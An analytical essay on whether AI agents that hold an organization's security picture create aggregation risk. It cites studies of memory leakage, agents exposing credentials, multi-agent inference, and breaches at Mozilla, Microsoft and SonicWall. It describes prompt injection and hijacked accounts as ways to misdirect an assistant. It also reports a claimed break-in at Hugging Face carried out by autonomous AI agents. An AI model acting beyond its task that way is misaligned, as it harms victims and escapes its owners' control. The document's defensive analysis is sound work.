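Premise 1 also compares the whole with its parts, so the full leak should be measured against partial leaks as well as against no leak. If two attackers who do not cooperate each receive a random half of the records, their two leaks together add about 6 points of risk at q = 0, while one full leak adds 100. At q = 0.6, the two halves add 50 points and the full leak adds 92. At q = 0.9, the figures are 37 and 41, so the full leak is only slightly worse. The full leak adds more risk for any q below 1, because the last missing fact is worth more to an attacker than the first one found, but the difference can become too small to justify much special protection.

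In a paper in Burns's volume, the database researchers Garvey, Lunt and Stickel had already proposed estimating the risk of an inference partly from how likely the reader is to know the missing facts. Their hypothetical reader was a person with a low clearance and some background knowledge. An attacker with a capable AI model can also search for the missing facts, which raises q.

Using a single value of q also oversimplifies, because some facts are harder to find than others. Suppose the attacker can find four of the five facts with probability 0.9 each and the last with probability only 0.1. With no leak, the chance of a complete path is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 7%. If only the hard fact leaks, the chance rises to 66%. Most of the danger then comes from one record. This resembles the view of Quist's classifiers that a set of puzzle pieces must contain a key piece. A company with paths like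 this might do better to guard the hard fact than the whole collection.

These figures all assume that the facts are independent, meaning that finding or leaking one does not change the chances for the others. Real facts tend to appear together. A wiki page about the test server may also name its account and the folder. If one discovery gives the attacker all five facts, then at q = 0.6 the chance without a leak is 60% instead of 8%, so the leak adds less. Similarly, if all five facts were in one file, a leak of half the records would contain the whole path half the time instead of 3% of the time.

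Correlation can also lower the owner's risk. If the path needs facts from two databases and a thief steals only one, the theft alone cannot complete the path. Uncertainty about the attacker's skill raises the estimated risk. If half of all attackers have a q of 0.3 and the other half 0.9, the average is still 0.6, but the chance of a complete path without a leak is about 30%, because the skilled attackers succeed much more often.

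Large organizations also have many paths, and an attacker may need only one. With 20 separate five-fact paths that share no facts, a leak of a random half of the facts completes at least one path 47% of the time, even when q is 0. At q = 0.6, an attacker with no leak completes at least one 80% of the time. Premise 1 therefore fits a well-defended organization with a few obscure paths better than a badly defended one, where the parts are already dangerous. The exception is an attacker who wants something that only a few of the paths reach, such as the weights of an unreleased model.

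Finally, an attacker who learns a complete path from a leak may still not reach the end of it. An exploit may fail, or a monitoring team may notice the intruder halfway.

### AISI's search of its own cloud

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has some evidence on how high q is in practice. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AISI staff used several leading models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's research platform. The copy ran on Amazon's cloud and had the same defences and monitoring as the real platform, but contained no real data. The imagined attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other researchers' data, gain further permissions or steal credentials.

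The staff tried three methods:

1. They gave a commercial coding agent the private source code and asked it to act as a security reviewer.
2. They ran a model as an autonomous agent inside the test environment, starting with a researcher's access.
3. A security researcher worked with a model interactively, approving each action and following up the best leads by hand.

The autonomous agent and the human-led search both found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data without those users doing anything. The path required five independent steps. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in usage fees, and usage fees for the whole project came to less than £1,000.

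The source-code review produced the most findings labelled "high" or "critical", and also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many were less serious than the model had rated them, or that nobody could exploit them in practice. Some were deliberate design choices, and for others the code already had a safeguard elsewhere that the model had not checked. Although the review took the least effort to start, it took the most human time, and that time came from the most senior engineers.

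Supporters of premise 1 can cite the five-step path as a real case of separate weaknesses that mattered because they could be combined. A checked record would be more useful to a thief than the code review's raw output, which was noisy enough that a thief would have had to sort it, as AISI's engineers did.

The exercise equally supports the view that attackers can rebuild the picture. Quist had made this objection about public documents, and it seems to hold here for a private system. The autonomous agent started with ordinary access, was given no finished map of the path, and found it by probing, at a price almost any criminal could afford.

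The result does not give a value for q because AISI does not report how many attempts failed or how many other paths the models missed. The models also started with a researcher's access, which an outsider would first have to get. An employee, or an intruder with one stolen login, can rebuild the picture more easily than a stranger on the internet, so the same leak would help the stranger more.

Searching also exposes the attacker to detection. A basic commercial alerting system missed all of the autonomous agent's activity, but a more advanced monitoring system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials. An intruder who already knew the path could skip most of those attempts. A leak can therefore help the attacker avoid detection even when q is high, and the simple calculation leaves this out.

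### Spotting a harmful combination in advance

A company might want to protect only the dangerous combinations of information, similar to the approach in section 1.7(e) of the US classification order. It would then have to recognize those combinations before an attacker does. In *Characterizing Mosaicing Inference Risk*, Rollings and Oard (2025) tested whether software can recognize them, with government declassification in mind.

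Rollings and Oard took 4,000 question-and-answer pairs from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that usually require combining facts from different Wikipedia passages. Each answer stood for a secret. They treated nine of the ten paragraphs supplied with each question as already public and the tenth as a document that officials were considering releasing. They then deleted the sentences of that document one at a time. A deletion protected the secret if a model could answer the question before it but not after.

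With one prompt, GPT-4o answered 2,370 of the questions correctly. It still answered 1,380 of those correctly after any single deletion. This offers some support for the view that a determined reader can work around a missing piece, although the model had probably seen much of Wikipedia in training and may have remembered some of the answers.

In the other 990 cases, at least one deletion would have worked, and the model chose a sentence that worked 54% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 70B had the same success rate. Rollings and Oard judge this to be no better than random. The success rate of random guessing depends on how many sentences would have worked. The documents typically had about four sentences, so if only one would have worked, a random guess would have succeeded about a quarter of the time. Beam Retriever, a program researchers had built for this kind of question, chose well in 94%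 of its cases.

Protection against one model did not carry over well to another. Rollings and Oard also found the best deletions against GPT-4o by trying each sentence, then tested them on Beam Retriever, where they achieved only 45% of the possible protection. A company that asked one model whether a partial export of its records was safe would learn little about whether it was safe from an attacker using a different model.

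These results are old for this field. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. Two newer studies are relevant, though neither repeats the sentence-picking test.

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) tested how well eleven models, including GPT-5, could rewrite texts so that they no longer revealed what a given security policy protected. The texts were mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, with some student essays. The most thorough approach removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts that a reader could have inferred, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones. Each test used a single text, so the results don't cover what a reader could infer by combining documents.

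*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to the mosaic problem. AI research agents were given 1,001 tasks, most of which required both private company documents and web searches. A second model saw only the search queries and tried to work out the company's secrets. In one example, an agent searches twice for the growth in a shop's online traffic, then runs a search on something else that mentions 15%. None of the queries reveals much alone, but together they suggest that the shop's traffic grew by 15%.

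Asking the agents to protect privacy had inconsistent effects, and training them only to do the task well made the leaks worse. But when Gurung and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty for queries that revealed secrets, alone or in combination, the share of tasks with a leak fell from 34.0% to 6.5%, and accuracy on the tasks rose from 48.7% to 58.1%. So a model can learn to avoid at least some harmful combinations, and the failure that Rollings and Oard found may owe more to prompting a general model in 2024 than to a lasting limit.

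Security records are easier to check than trivia questions, because a team can often test a suspected attack path on a copy of the system. But the team can only test paths that someone has thought of. A file that seems harmless today may supply the missing fact for a path that nobody discovers until next month, so a company that protects only the known combinations will miss others.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

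Security engineers have an older reason to doubt premise 1. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Engineers now apply the principle well beyond ciphers. A defence that fails as soon as outsiders learn how it works is a poor one, and its owner should repair it instead of hiding the description. On this view, an organization that would suffer badly from losing its security picture has weak security, and extra protection for the picture would only hide the weakness.

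This is right about much of what the picture contains. Many organizations run open-source software and do not collapse as a result. The network layout, the general threat model and the ordinary firewall policy are all part of the design in Kerckhoffs's sense, so a sound organization should be able to survive their disclosure, even if it would prefer not to publish them.

But besides the design, the picture includes passwords and access tokens, which work like keys and end up in configuration files and tickets. It also includes exceptions to the design. For example, a rule may allow only the finance team's computers to reach the payroll server, while a temporary rule that everyone has forgotten about also lets in a contractor's home computer. An intruder would much rather know about the exception than the original rule.

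Unfixed flaws are the hardest case for someone who relies on Kerckhoffs's principle. They act like keys the owner never issued, because anyone who knows about one may be able to get in. Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change a cipher's key at will, and an organization cannot do that with a flaw. Its engineers have to write a patch, test it and install it on every machine, and OpenAI found during its own repairs that some finished patches had not reached all of them. Secrecy is a bad permanent defence, but it may be one of the few available in the weeks before a flaw is repaired.

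The most sensitive parts of the picture also go out of date fastest. In Ashby and colleagues' example of broken circuits, the danger lasts only until a technician restores a link. An attack path works only while every fact in it is true, which helps the defender. Suppose each of the five facts in a stolen path has an 80% chance of still being true a month later, and that the facts change independently. The probability that the whole path still works after a month is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A thief who copies the records once therefore has to use them quickly, but one who can keep reading them can wait, because the organization's system keeps adding new paths as old ones are closed.

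## Where the picture sits: context, stored memory, credentials and weights

An AI system has several parts with different lifetimes, so an organization that accepts premise 1 still has to decide which parts to secure. The security picture can be in the context of a running task, in stored memory and search indexes, in logs and transcripts, or in the model's weights. The system also has credentials and tool connections, which do not contain the picture but can be used to rebuild it.

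| Place | What it contains | How long it lasts | Who can read it | What the owner can do after a loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | The files, tool output and instructions the agent has read so far | Until the run ends, and sometimes briefly in a cache | The agent, the staff who run it, the provider's servers | End the run, though the thief keeps any copy |
| Stored memory and search indexes | Notes, summaries, findings, and numerical versions of the text | Until someone deletes it | Every agent and employee with access to the store | Delete entries and repair the weaknesses they describe |
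| Logs and transcripts | What the agent read, ran and wrote | Often 30 days at a provider, sometimes years | Operations staff, and a few reviewers at the provider | Delete them unless a legal or safety hold applies, and change any passwords in them |
| Credentials and tool connections | Logins and keys | Until they expire or someone revokes them | Often the agent itself, and anyone who can open its configuration files | Revoke and replace them |
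| Weights | The picture only if someone trained the model on it | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Anyone who can query the model may extract some of it | Go back to a version that never saw the data, though stolen copies remain |

### The context of a running task

The context can hold more detail than any other place, but the software normally discards it once the run ends. A provider may briefly keep a copy in working memory to avoid processing the same text twice. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes one such feature, in which the company holds a conversation in encrypted memory, never writes it to permanent storage, and deletes it within an hour of its last use.

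During a run, anyone who can question the agent may learn something about its context, and training the agent to refuse does not fully prevent this. A model calculates each word from everything in its context, so a secret there slightly changes the wording of answers about other things. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that harmless answers carry some information about a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it. In one experiment, a model trained for the attack recovered full Social Security numbers from realistic test agents. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) found a similar effect for observers with their own copy of the model's weights.

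These attacks seem best suited to short secrets with a known format, such as an internal server address. To recover a whole network layout, an intruder would probably need an enormous number of answers.

### Four hundred firewall rules

Suppose an agent reads 400 firewall rules, perhaps 8,000 words in all, writes a two-page summary of the weak points, and ends its run. The summary names five problems, including a forgotten rule that lets a contractor's home computer reach the payroll server.

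A thief might prefer the summary to the rules, even though everything in it follows from them, because analyzing the rules takes time. A person who spent five minutes on each of the 400 rules alone would need 33 hours. Firewalls also often apply rules in order, so the effect of one rule can depend on another, and 400 rules make 79,800 pairs. A thief with a capable model could do the work much faster, which makes the summary less valuable and more like the clerical compilations that Quist thought were not worth classifying. But if the agent also tested the five weak points on the live network, a thief with only the rules would have to repeat those tests and risk detection.

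The full set of rules is still more useful than the summary to some intruders. Someone with an unusual target might need one of the 395 rules the summary leaves out. The agent may also have misjudged the five rules it included, as the models in AISI's source-code review often did.

When the run ends, the 400 rules disappear from the context. The two pages remain in a ticket or a shared folder, because the agent wrote them for someone to use later. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, examined 45 real sessions of coding agents and found 24 pairs in which one session used material from the other, after a median gap of 8.8 days. An organization that deleted every summary at the end of the run would therefore lose much of the benefit of having agents write them.

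Once staff correct the five rules, the summary is of little use to a thief, whereas the complete list of rules still reveals almost as much about the network as before. Correcting the rules quickly may protect the organization better than guarding the summary, and staff can delete the summary afterwards.

### Stored memory and search indexes

Most of the lasting picture is in stored memory, such as OpenAI's SECURITY.md files and Cloudflare's database of findings. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, argues that such memory shifts the privacy problem beyond the older concern that a model had memorized its training data, because an agent can also save information that nobody authorized it to keep and expose it later.

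A harmless note can become sensitive after the agent has written it. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A directory entry in a later session shows that the code stands for counselling at a named clinic. Together, the sessions reveal who is going to counselling, where and when, although no single session does.

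Yang and colleagues built 288 invented cases of this kind. They gave the sessions in order to six memory systems, then gave an answering model an ordinary task that did not require the secret. A case counted as a leak if at least two of three answers stated the complete secret. The six systems leaked in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, compared with 22.9% when the answering model saw the full history and none when it saw no history. The answering model was small and completed only about a fifth of the tasks at best, so the exact rates may not apply to leading models.

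Another test by Yang and colleagues is more useful for deciding what to protect. They replaced the names and identifiers that connected records with separate labels, and looked only at cases where the service, place and date were all still visible. Leaks from one memory system, MemGPT, fell from 15.0% to 1.9%, and leaks from the full history, presented session by session, fell from 25.6% to 8.7%. Much of the risk therefore came from the links between records. A security team could similarly give a server a different label in each note, but an agent repairing the server needs those links too. In the experiment, answers also became less helpful and refusals rose.

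Condensing notes can also introduce claims that nobody made. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that processed two emails about severance pay, one giving £15,000 and the other £25,000. It saved them in memory as a range for European staff, and later told a third employee to expect £20,000, a figure in neither email. A security agent that merged two findings this way might report an attack path that does not exist, or correctly identify one that appears in neither finding.

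Al-Tawaha and colleagues compared eight memory designs as harmless material accumulated. They used the same test questions at each stage, so changes in the questions could not explain the result. Safety declined fastest in designs that searched widely through old material, and frequent use of condensed notes tended to reduce safety further. On two invented sets of office records, the worst designs reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while one that favoured recent text mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers had picked questions likely to cause violations, so ordinary use should produce fewer.

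Their test of developer agents is closer to security work. They planted unique strings in credential files and gave the agents 20 routine jobs. The agents were allowed to read the files but should never have repeated the strings. The agents' memory held from zero to 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of unrelated material, and exposure increased with the amount in all seven combinations of model and platform. With GPT-5.4, it reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another. No agent flagged the problem. These models are no longer the newest. The failure did not require an attacker. In one example, an agent exposed the credentials while following its own earlier note on how to run a health check.

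Telling an agent to be discreet has mixed results. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated a support agent talking to a user with 24 personal attributes. Giving the agent memory increased the share of attributes that someone could infer from the record, and the increase grew over the sessions. This was partly because the agent's guesses entered the record when the user didn't correct them. An instruction not to state or assume attributes reduced leakage to about the same level as without memory. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, a privacy instruction roughly halved MemGPT's leaks but barely changed those of another system, A-Mem. A separate model that filtered the answers nearly eliminated leaks from both.

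Search indexes need protection as well. To let an agent search by meaning, software converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted a program that turns embeddings back into text. For one commercial embedding model, the program exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones. The passages were 60 to 80 characters long, and the results cover only one method of attack. But a firewall rule can be that short, and if an organization deletes a note and leaves its embedding in the index, the text may still be recoverable.

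### Questions to several agents

An organization could give each agent a different part of the picture, but someone able to question all of them might still put it together, even if every agent answered in good faith. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests this with 119 invented scenarios. In the paper's example, one agent matches customer numbers to names, another matches the numbers to purchases, and a third has insurance claims. Their combined answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test and may be worried about his heart.

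The attacker was a model with a correct plan for which agents to ask and what to ask them, so the results approximate the worst case. The defending agents had to answer harmless combinations of questions but block sensitive ones. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, agents based on Qwen3-32B blocked the attacker in 31% of sensitive scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro agents in 34%, and GPT-5 agents in 71%.

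Patil and colleagues then asked each agent to consider what the questioner might already know and be trying to find out. Blocking rose to 89–97%, but success on harmless requests fell to 53–62%. In another version, the agents shared their histories of questions and answers, and any one of them could veto a reply. These agents blocked 86–90% of the sensitive scenarios and completed 66–70% of the harmless ones. The best method on any model handled both halves of a matched pair correctly only 62% of the time.

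The three models are old now, and GPT-5 already did much better than the others without special instructions. When given a list of sensitive combinations and the history of questions it had been asked, it blocked 92%. The same information didn't help Qwen3-32B, so the improvement seems to depend on a capable model. The version with shared histories also had a drawback, because it created a new record of what people had asked across all the agents.

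### Logs and transcripts

A transcript usually records what the agent read as well as what it wrote, so the 400 firewall rules may remain there in full after the context is gone.

Passwords and keys also accumulate in transcripts. Khan and Kumar K S found credential-like strings in 1,326 records from 16 of their 45 sessions. The 208 matches they were most confident about were all copies of five keys. Replacing those keys would make every copy useless and would be much less work than finding and deleting all 208.

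A key can end up in a transcript without anyone typing it. *SlotGuard* (2026) describes an agent session in which a debugging command listed the programs running on a computer. One line of the list contained a key for a cloud AI service, in a form that many automatic scanners would miss. One remedy is to log less. Khan and Kumar K S built a record that keeps evidence of each action without the text, and it took up a fifth as much space as the raw transcripts.

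When an organization uses a commercial model, the provider may have a copy too. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company has kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days since June 9, 2026, including for many business customers whose data it previously did not keep. Anthropic explains that some attacks only become visible across many requests, which makes aggregation an argument for keeping records together. A customer that scanned its whole network every night would have about 30 versions of its security picture in those records at any time.

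By default, no Anthropic staff can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as when an automatic system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for up to two years. Security work may be more likely than most to be flagged because it involves detailed descriptions of attacks.

Customers objected to the 30-day rule, and on September 2, Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was backing away from it because companies found it difficult to use the models with sensitive information. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, the rule still applies to Claude Fable 5.2 unless Anthropic expressly authorizes an exception, for which some organizations are eligible.

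OpenAI similarly removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days by default, unless the law requires it to keep them. It also offers zero data retention, but warns that some features may still store data under that arrangement. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes OpenAI's trial of a system meant to detect misuse across related requests without keeping the customer's data.

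How long data is kept can depend as much on the feature used as on the general policy. Anthropic keeps large batch jobs for 29 days, uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them, and transcripts of agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. For organizations that use its compliance service, transcripts of some sessions on employees' own computers are kept for six years by default.

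### Knowing the picture and being able to rebuild it

Because a stolen summary goes out of date, an intruder may gain more from a stolen login, which can be used to generate a new summary every day until someone revokes the login. AISI's autonomous agent found its attack path without a map, so an intruder with a security agent's login and a capable model may not need the security agent's notes.

Premise 2, that AI systems now hold the whole picture, can therefore mean either that a system has a copy of the picture or that it has enough access to compile one on demand. The broad access that Brockman recommends lets an agent compile the picture from the first day, before it has written anything. The system could therefore be well worth stealing from even if the company keeps no memory or transcripts.

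The two kinds of loss also need different responses. If a login is stolen, the organization can revoke it once it notices the theft, so the thief learns nothing more through it. If a document is stolen, the organization has to change what the document describes, for instance by fixing a vulnerability or moving a server, because the thief still has the information. A stolen login usually requires both responses, since the thief may have copied documents before losing access. Some credentials also allow changes, so an intruder could weaken a firewall as well as read its rules.

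Many of the connections between agents and tools seem hard to manage in this way. Agents often reach tools through MCP servers, small programs that follow a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which found that 88% require credentials. 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which may work for anyone who copies them, and only 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that can issue limited, short-lived permissions. A survey of public code on GitHub found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

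These figures describe public projects, and a careful security team may do better. *Agent Authenticator* also lists faults that can affect private systems. Agents' credentials often allow far more than the task requires and last far longer than the task. A service also may not be able to tell an agent's actions from those of the employee whose login the agent uses. Staff investigating a theft would then struggle to work out which parts of the picture the thief had read.

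### The weights

A general model produces each word from its weights and its context. Using the model changes the context but not the weights, so configurations that it sees only in its context are not stored in its weights.

Training is a separate process. In its simplest form, software measures how badly the model predicts a passage x, a quantity called the loss L, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it:

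θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ; x)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The firewall rules can affect the weights only if someone uses them as x; otherwise, the weights are unchanged after the run.

An agent that recites a rule word for word may be copying it from the context. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out that capable models repeat a text on request equally well whether or not they trained on it. A fair test would compare how readily the model produces the real rules and similar invented ones in a new session without the rules.

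The situation changes if an organization fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on the organization's own data. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned small models on a million short passages, passing through the data once. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 50. They excluded passages that the model could already complete before fine-tuning.

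| Fine-tuning data | Passages that a 1.4-billion-parameter model memorized |
| --- | --- |
| General web text | 0.015% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.31% |
| Code | 2.56% |
| Chat transcripts | 4.09% |
| Emails | 4.59% |

The data a security agent handles looks more like the bottom half of the table. Borkar and colleagues attribute much of the memorization of chats and emails to duplicated and templated text, and configuration files are also repetitive. Larger models memorized more. In one model family, a tenfold increase in size would multiply the memorization rate by about 2.5 to 7, depending on the data.

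Borkar and colleagues could also predict many of the memorized passages before training. For web text, inspecting the riskiest 1% of passages caught 95% of those that the 1.4-billion-parameter model later memorized. The same check caught only 33% for code and 7% for chat transcripts, so a company cleaning its agents' transcripts before training would have to inspect far more of them.

Removing exact duplicates from training data has limited benefit because altered copies also strengthen a model's memory of a passage. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) planted artificial 100-token passages in training data, along with altered copies, and measured how well an attacker could tell that a passage had been in the data. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced strengthened the memory 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy, and one with half replaced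 strengthened it 13% to 19% as much.

An organization's configuration files change a little each day, so nightly transcripts would contain many such near-copies. If the same rates applied, 30 transcripts with a tenth of the text changed would have about the same effect as 18 to 20 exact copies. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, describes a similar case in which colleagues ask a chatbot for help with different documents about one confidential project. A model trained on all their prompts might memorize the details those prompts have in common.

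Shilov and colleagues found, though, that the memorization was mostly of wording, and that paraphrases added to it mainly through the words they shared with the original. A weakness that agents describe differently each time should therefore be harder to extract word for word than a configuration line that never changes. However, tests of exact wording can miss a fact that the model has learned and can express in different words.

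The fine-tuning method also affects how easily training text can be extracted. Many companies use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that models fine-tuned this way remained highly resistant to extraction, even under looser definitions of memorization. That makes LoRA a sensible choice for a company that wants a model to learn its coding style. However, a failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes experiments in which further fine-tuning caused ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training.

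For most customers of a commercial model, the provider's policy determines whether their security data is used to train the model. Anthropic promises not to train on the data it retains unless the customer expressly permits it. Under such terms, a thief who stole the model's weights would not get the customer's firewall rules. An organization that fine-tunes a model on its own tickets and transcripts has no such assurance, and neither does an AI lab that trains new models on the work of its own security agents.

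## How the picture can be lost

Premise 3 is that whoever has the security picture can lose it. Taken literally, this is almost trivial, because thieves have taken nearly every kind of record that companies keep. It matters for the argument only if attackers actually steal collected security information and do harm with it, and if AI systems that hold such information are exposed in the same way. There is good public evidence of the thefts, patchy evidence of what the thieves did afterwards, and little evidence about AI systems.

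### Four routes

An organization can lose its security picture in four main ways:

1. Theft of the store. An intruder copies the records from wherever they sit, such as a database of findings or a folder of backups.
2. Misdirection of the assistant. The attacker gets the AI system to fetch or reveal the records. This can happen through prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in material the model reads and the model treats it as an instruction. It can also happen through a hijacked account, which lets the attacker give the assistant orders as if they came from an employee.
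3. Exposure through a supplier. The organization hands records to another company, and that company loses them.
4. Misuse by an insider. Someone with legitimate access takes records the employer never meant to let out, as Edward Snowden did at the US National Security Agency (NSA).

These routes overlap. A loss through a supplier usually begins with a theft from the supplier's store, and an outsider with a stolen password looks much like an insider. Only misdirection is specific to AI systems. *AI and cyber security*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), lists prompt injection among the serious flaws of generative AI. A thief who controls an assistant can ask it in plain language which systems are weakest, instead of having to work out what to search for in a database.

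An AI system can also act beyond its task with no attacker involved. For example, Brockman attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to a group of AI agents working autonomously.

### The bug trackers at Mozilla and Microsoft

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, records software flaws in a database called Bugzilla. Most of it is public, but only privileged users can read reports of security flaws that are still dangerous. Mozilla disclosed in *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) that someone had broken into one of those users' accounts. The user had apparently reused a password that was exposed in a data breach at another website. Mozilla confirmed unauthorized access from September 2014 onwards and found some signs of it from a year earlier.

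Bugzilla logs which reports each account opens, so Mozilla could work out that the attacker had read 185 non-public reports. Of these, 110 were restricted for reasons other than software security, 22 described minor security problems, and 53 described severe vulnerabilities. The released version of Firefox already had fixes for 43 of the severe vulnerabilities when the attacker opened the reports.

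That left ten severe flaws that the attacker knew about before users had a fix. The attacker knew about two of them for less than a week before the fix, five for between 7 and 36 days, and the other three for 131, 157 and 335 days.

Mozilla believes the attacker used one of the ten. Someone exploited that flaw to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a news site in Russia, and Mozilla patched it on August 6, 2015. Mozilla found no sign that anyone had exploited the other nine, including the three with the longest head starts. In its account, Mozilla does not explain how it ruled out an independent discovery of the same flaw, so the link is well informed but not proven.

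The dates also indicate that continued access was more useful to the attacker than a single copy would have been, as the earlier calculation about ageing attack paths would suggest. The attacker had known about the flaw used in the attack for less than 36 days before the patch, so the attacker must have opened the report after the start of July 2015, at least nine months after the earliest confirmed access. Someone who had copied the tracker once in September 2014 and left might well have missed that flaw.

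Mozilla responded by reducing the number of privileged users, requiring them to use two-factor authentication, limiting what each could see, and auditing their activity more often. Most of these measures would also help against a dishonest employee.

Microsoft had suffered a similar theft about two years earlier but did not disclose it. Menn (2017), in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013*, reported for Reuters that a skilled hacking group had broken into the company's internal bug database, which described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used software. The report relies mainly on separate interviews with five former employees. Microsoft declined to discuss the incident.

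Microsoft discovered the breach in early 2013, after the same group had broken into Apple, Facebook and Twitter by infecting employees' Mac computers. According to the former employees, the database had little protection beyond a password. In a public statement that February, Microsoft mentioned a small number of infected computers but not the bugs.

People familiar with the case disagree about whether the database helped attackers breach other organizations. Microsoft compared the dates of later breaches elsewhere with the dates when each flaw entered the database and when Microsoft patched it. The former employees said that attackers had used flaws from the database, but that the study concluded they could have learned about them from other sources. Two current employees said the company stood by that conclusion. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to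 settle the question.

The doubters had good reason to question Microsoft's study, which could easily have found nothing even if the thieves had used the stolen flaws many times. To find out when attacks began, Microsoft relied partly on automatic reports that computers send after a crash. Some security experts told Reuters that sophisticated attacks mostly don't cause crashes, and that the most sensitive machines are the least likely to send such reports.

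The former employees said Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months. The company also separated the database from the corporate network and began to require two authentications. Mark Weatherford, a senior US cybersecurity official in 2013, told Menn that companies should protect their bug databases as strictly as their intellectual property. He had not known about the breach, so he was speaking about such databases in general. His standard is also weaker than premise 4, which would rank the combined picture above any single part.

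A theft from the NSA did more visible damage. Someone stole and published a stockpile of the agency's hacking tools, and in 2017 attackers used them in WannaCry, which hit UK hospitals and other facilities. Because the tools were finished, attackers had less work to do than if they had stolen written bug reports. A store of findings that includes evidence of working exploits, like the one OpenAI's agents produce, would probably save an attacker more work than Mozilla's tracker but less than the NSA's stockpile.

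### SonicWall's backups and F5's unfixed flaws

SonicWall, a firewall vendor, let customers back up their firewall settings to its cloud. Each backup is a full snapshot of a device's configuration, which staff can use to restore the device or set up a replacement. In September 2025 SonicWall announced that an intruder had accessed some of these files. According to CISA's *SonicWall Releases Advisory for Customers after Security Incident* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, the intruder used brute force, which generally means automated guessing, against the customer web portal.

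SonicWall first estimated that the theft affected fewer than 5% of firewalls. Three weeks later, it stated that the intruder had accessed the backups of every customer who had used the service. The first figure is a share of firewalls and the second is a share of customers, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how far off the estimate was. But a customer who relaxed after reading the first announcement may have responded three weeks late.

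The files contained much of each customer's defensive configuration. SonicWall encrypts the passwords and keys in each file but only encodes the rest, which anyone can easily decode. It adds another layer of encryption to files stored in its cloud, but the download service removes that layer before sending a file. An intruder who used the service as customers do would therefore have received readable firewall settings.

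SonicWall told customers to replace the credentials anyway. It also gave them lists of affected devices and marked those running internet-facing services as the highest priority. A customer can change a password in an afternoon, but changing the network layout and access rules that a thief has read may take much longer.

SonicWall's *Cloud Backup Security Incident Investigation Complete and Strengthened Cyber Resilience* reports that Mandiant, the security firm that investigated the theft, attributed it to a state-sponsored group and found it unrelated to ongoing Akira ransomware attacks on firewalls.

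One customer, Marquis Software Solutions, disagrees. Marquis, which supplies software to banks, sued SonicWall after a ransomware attack. SC Media's *Marquis takes legal action against SonicWall over ransomware intrusion* reports Marquis's claim that the attackers got into its network with stolen firewall details, including emergency passcodes. Investigators initially blamed an unpatched firewall, but Marquis later determined that its firewall was fully up to date, according to teiss' *Marquis Software Solutions sues SonicWall over ransomware breach impacting 74 US banks*. TechRadar's *Marquis confirms data breach, point finger of blame at SonicWall firewall* reports that SonicWall denies a direct connection.

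The timing does not settle the dispute. teiss dates the attack on Marquis to August 14, 2025, a few weeks before SonicWall noticed suspicious downloads. But the intruder could have been downloading files before anyone noticed, and the lawsuit alleges that a change to SonicWall's code opened the gap in February. Both companies have money at stake. If Marquis is right, attackers used a stolen configuration to get into its systems even though its firewall was fully patched. That would support the argument more strongly than anything in the Mozilla case.

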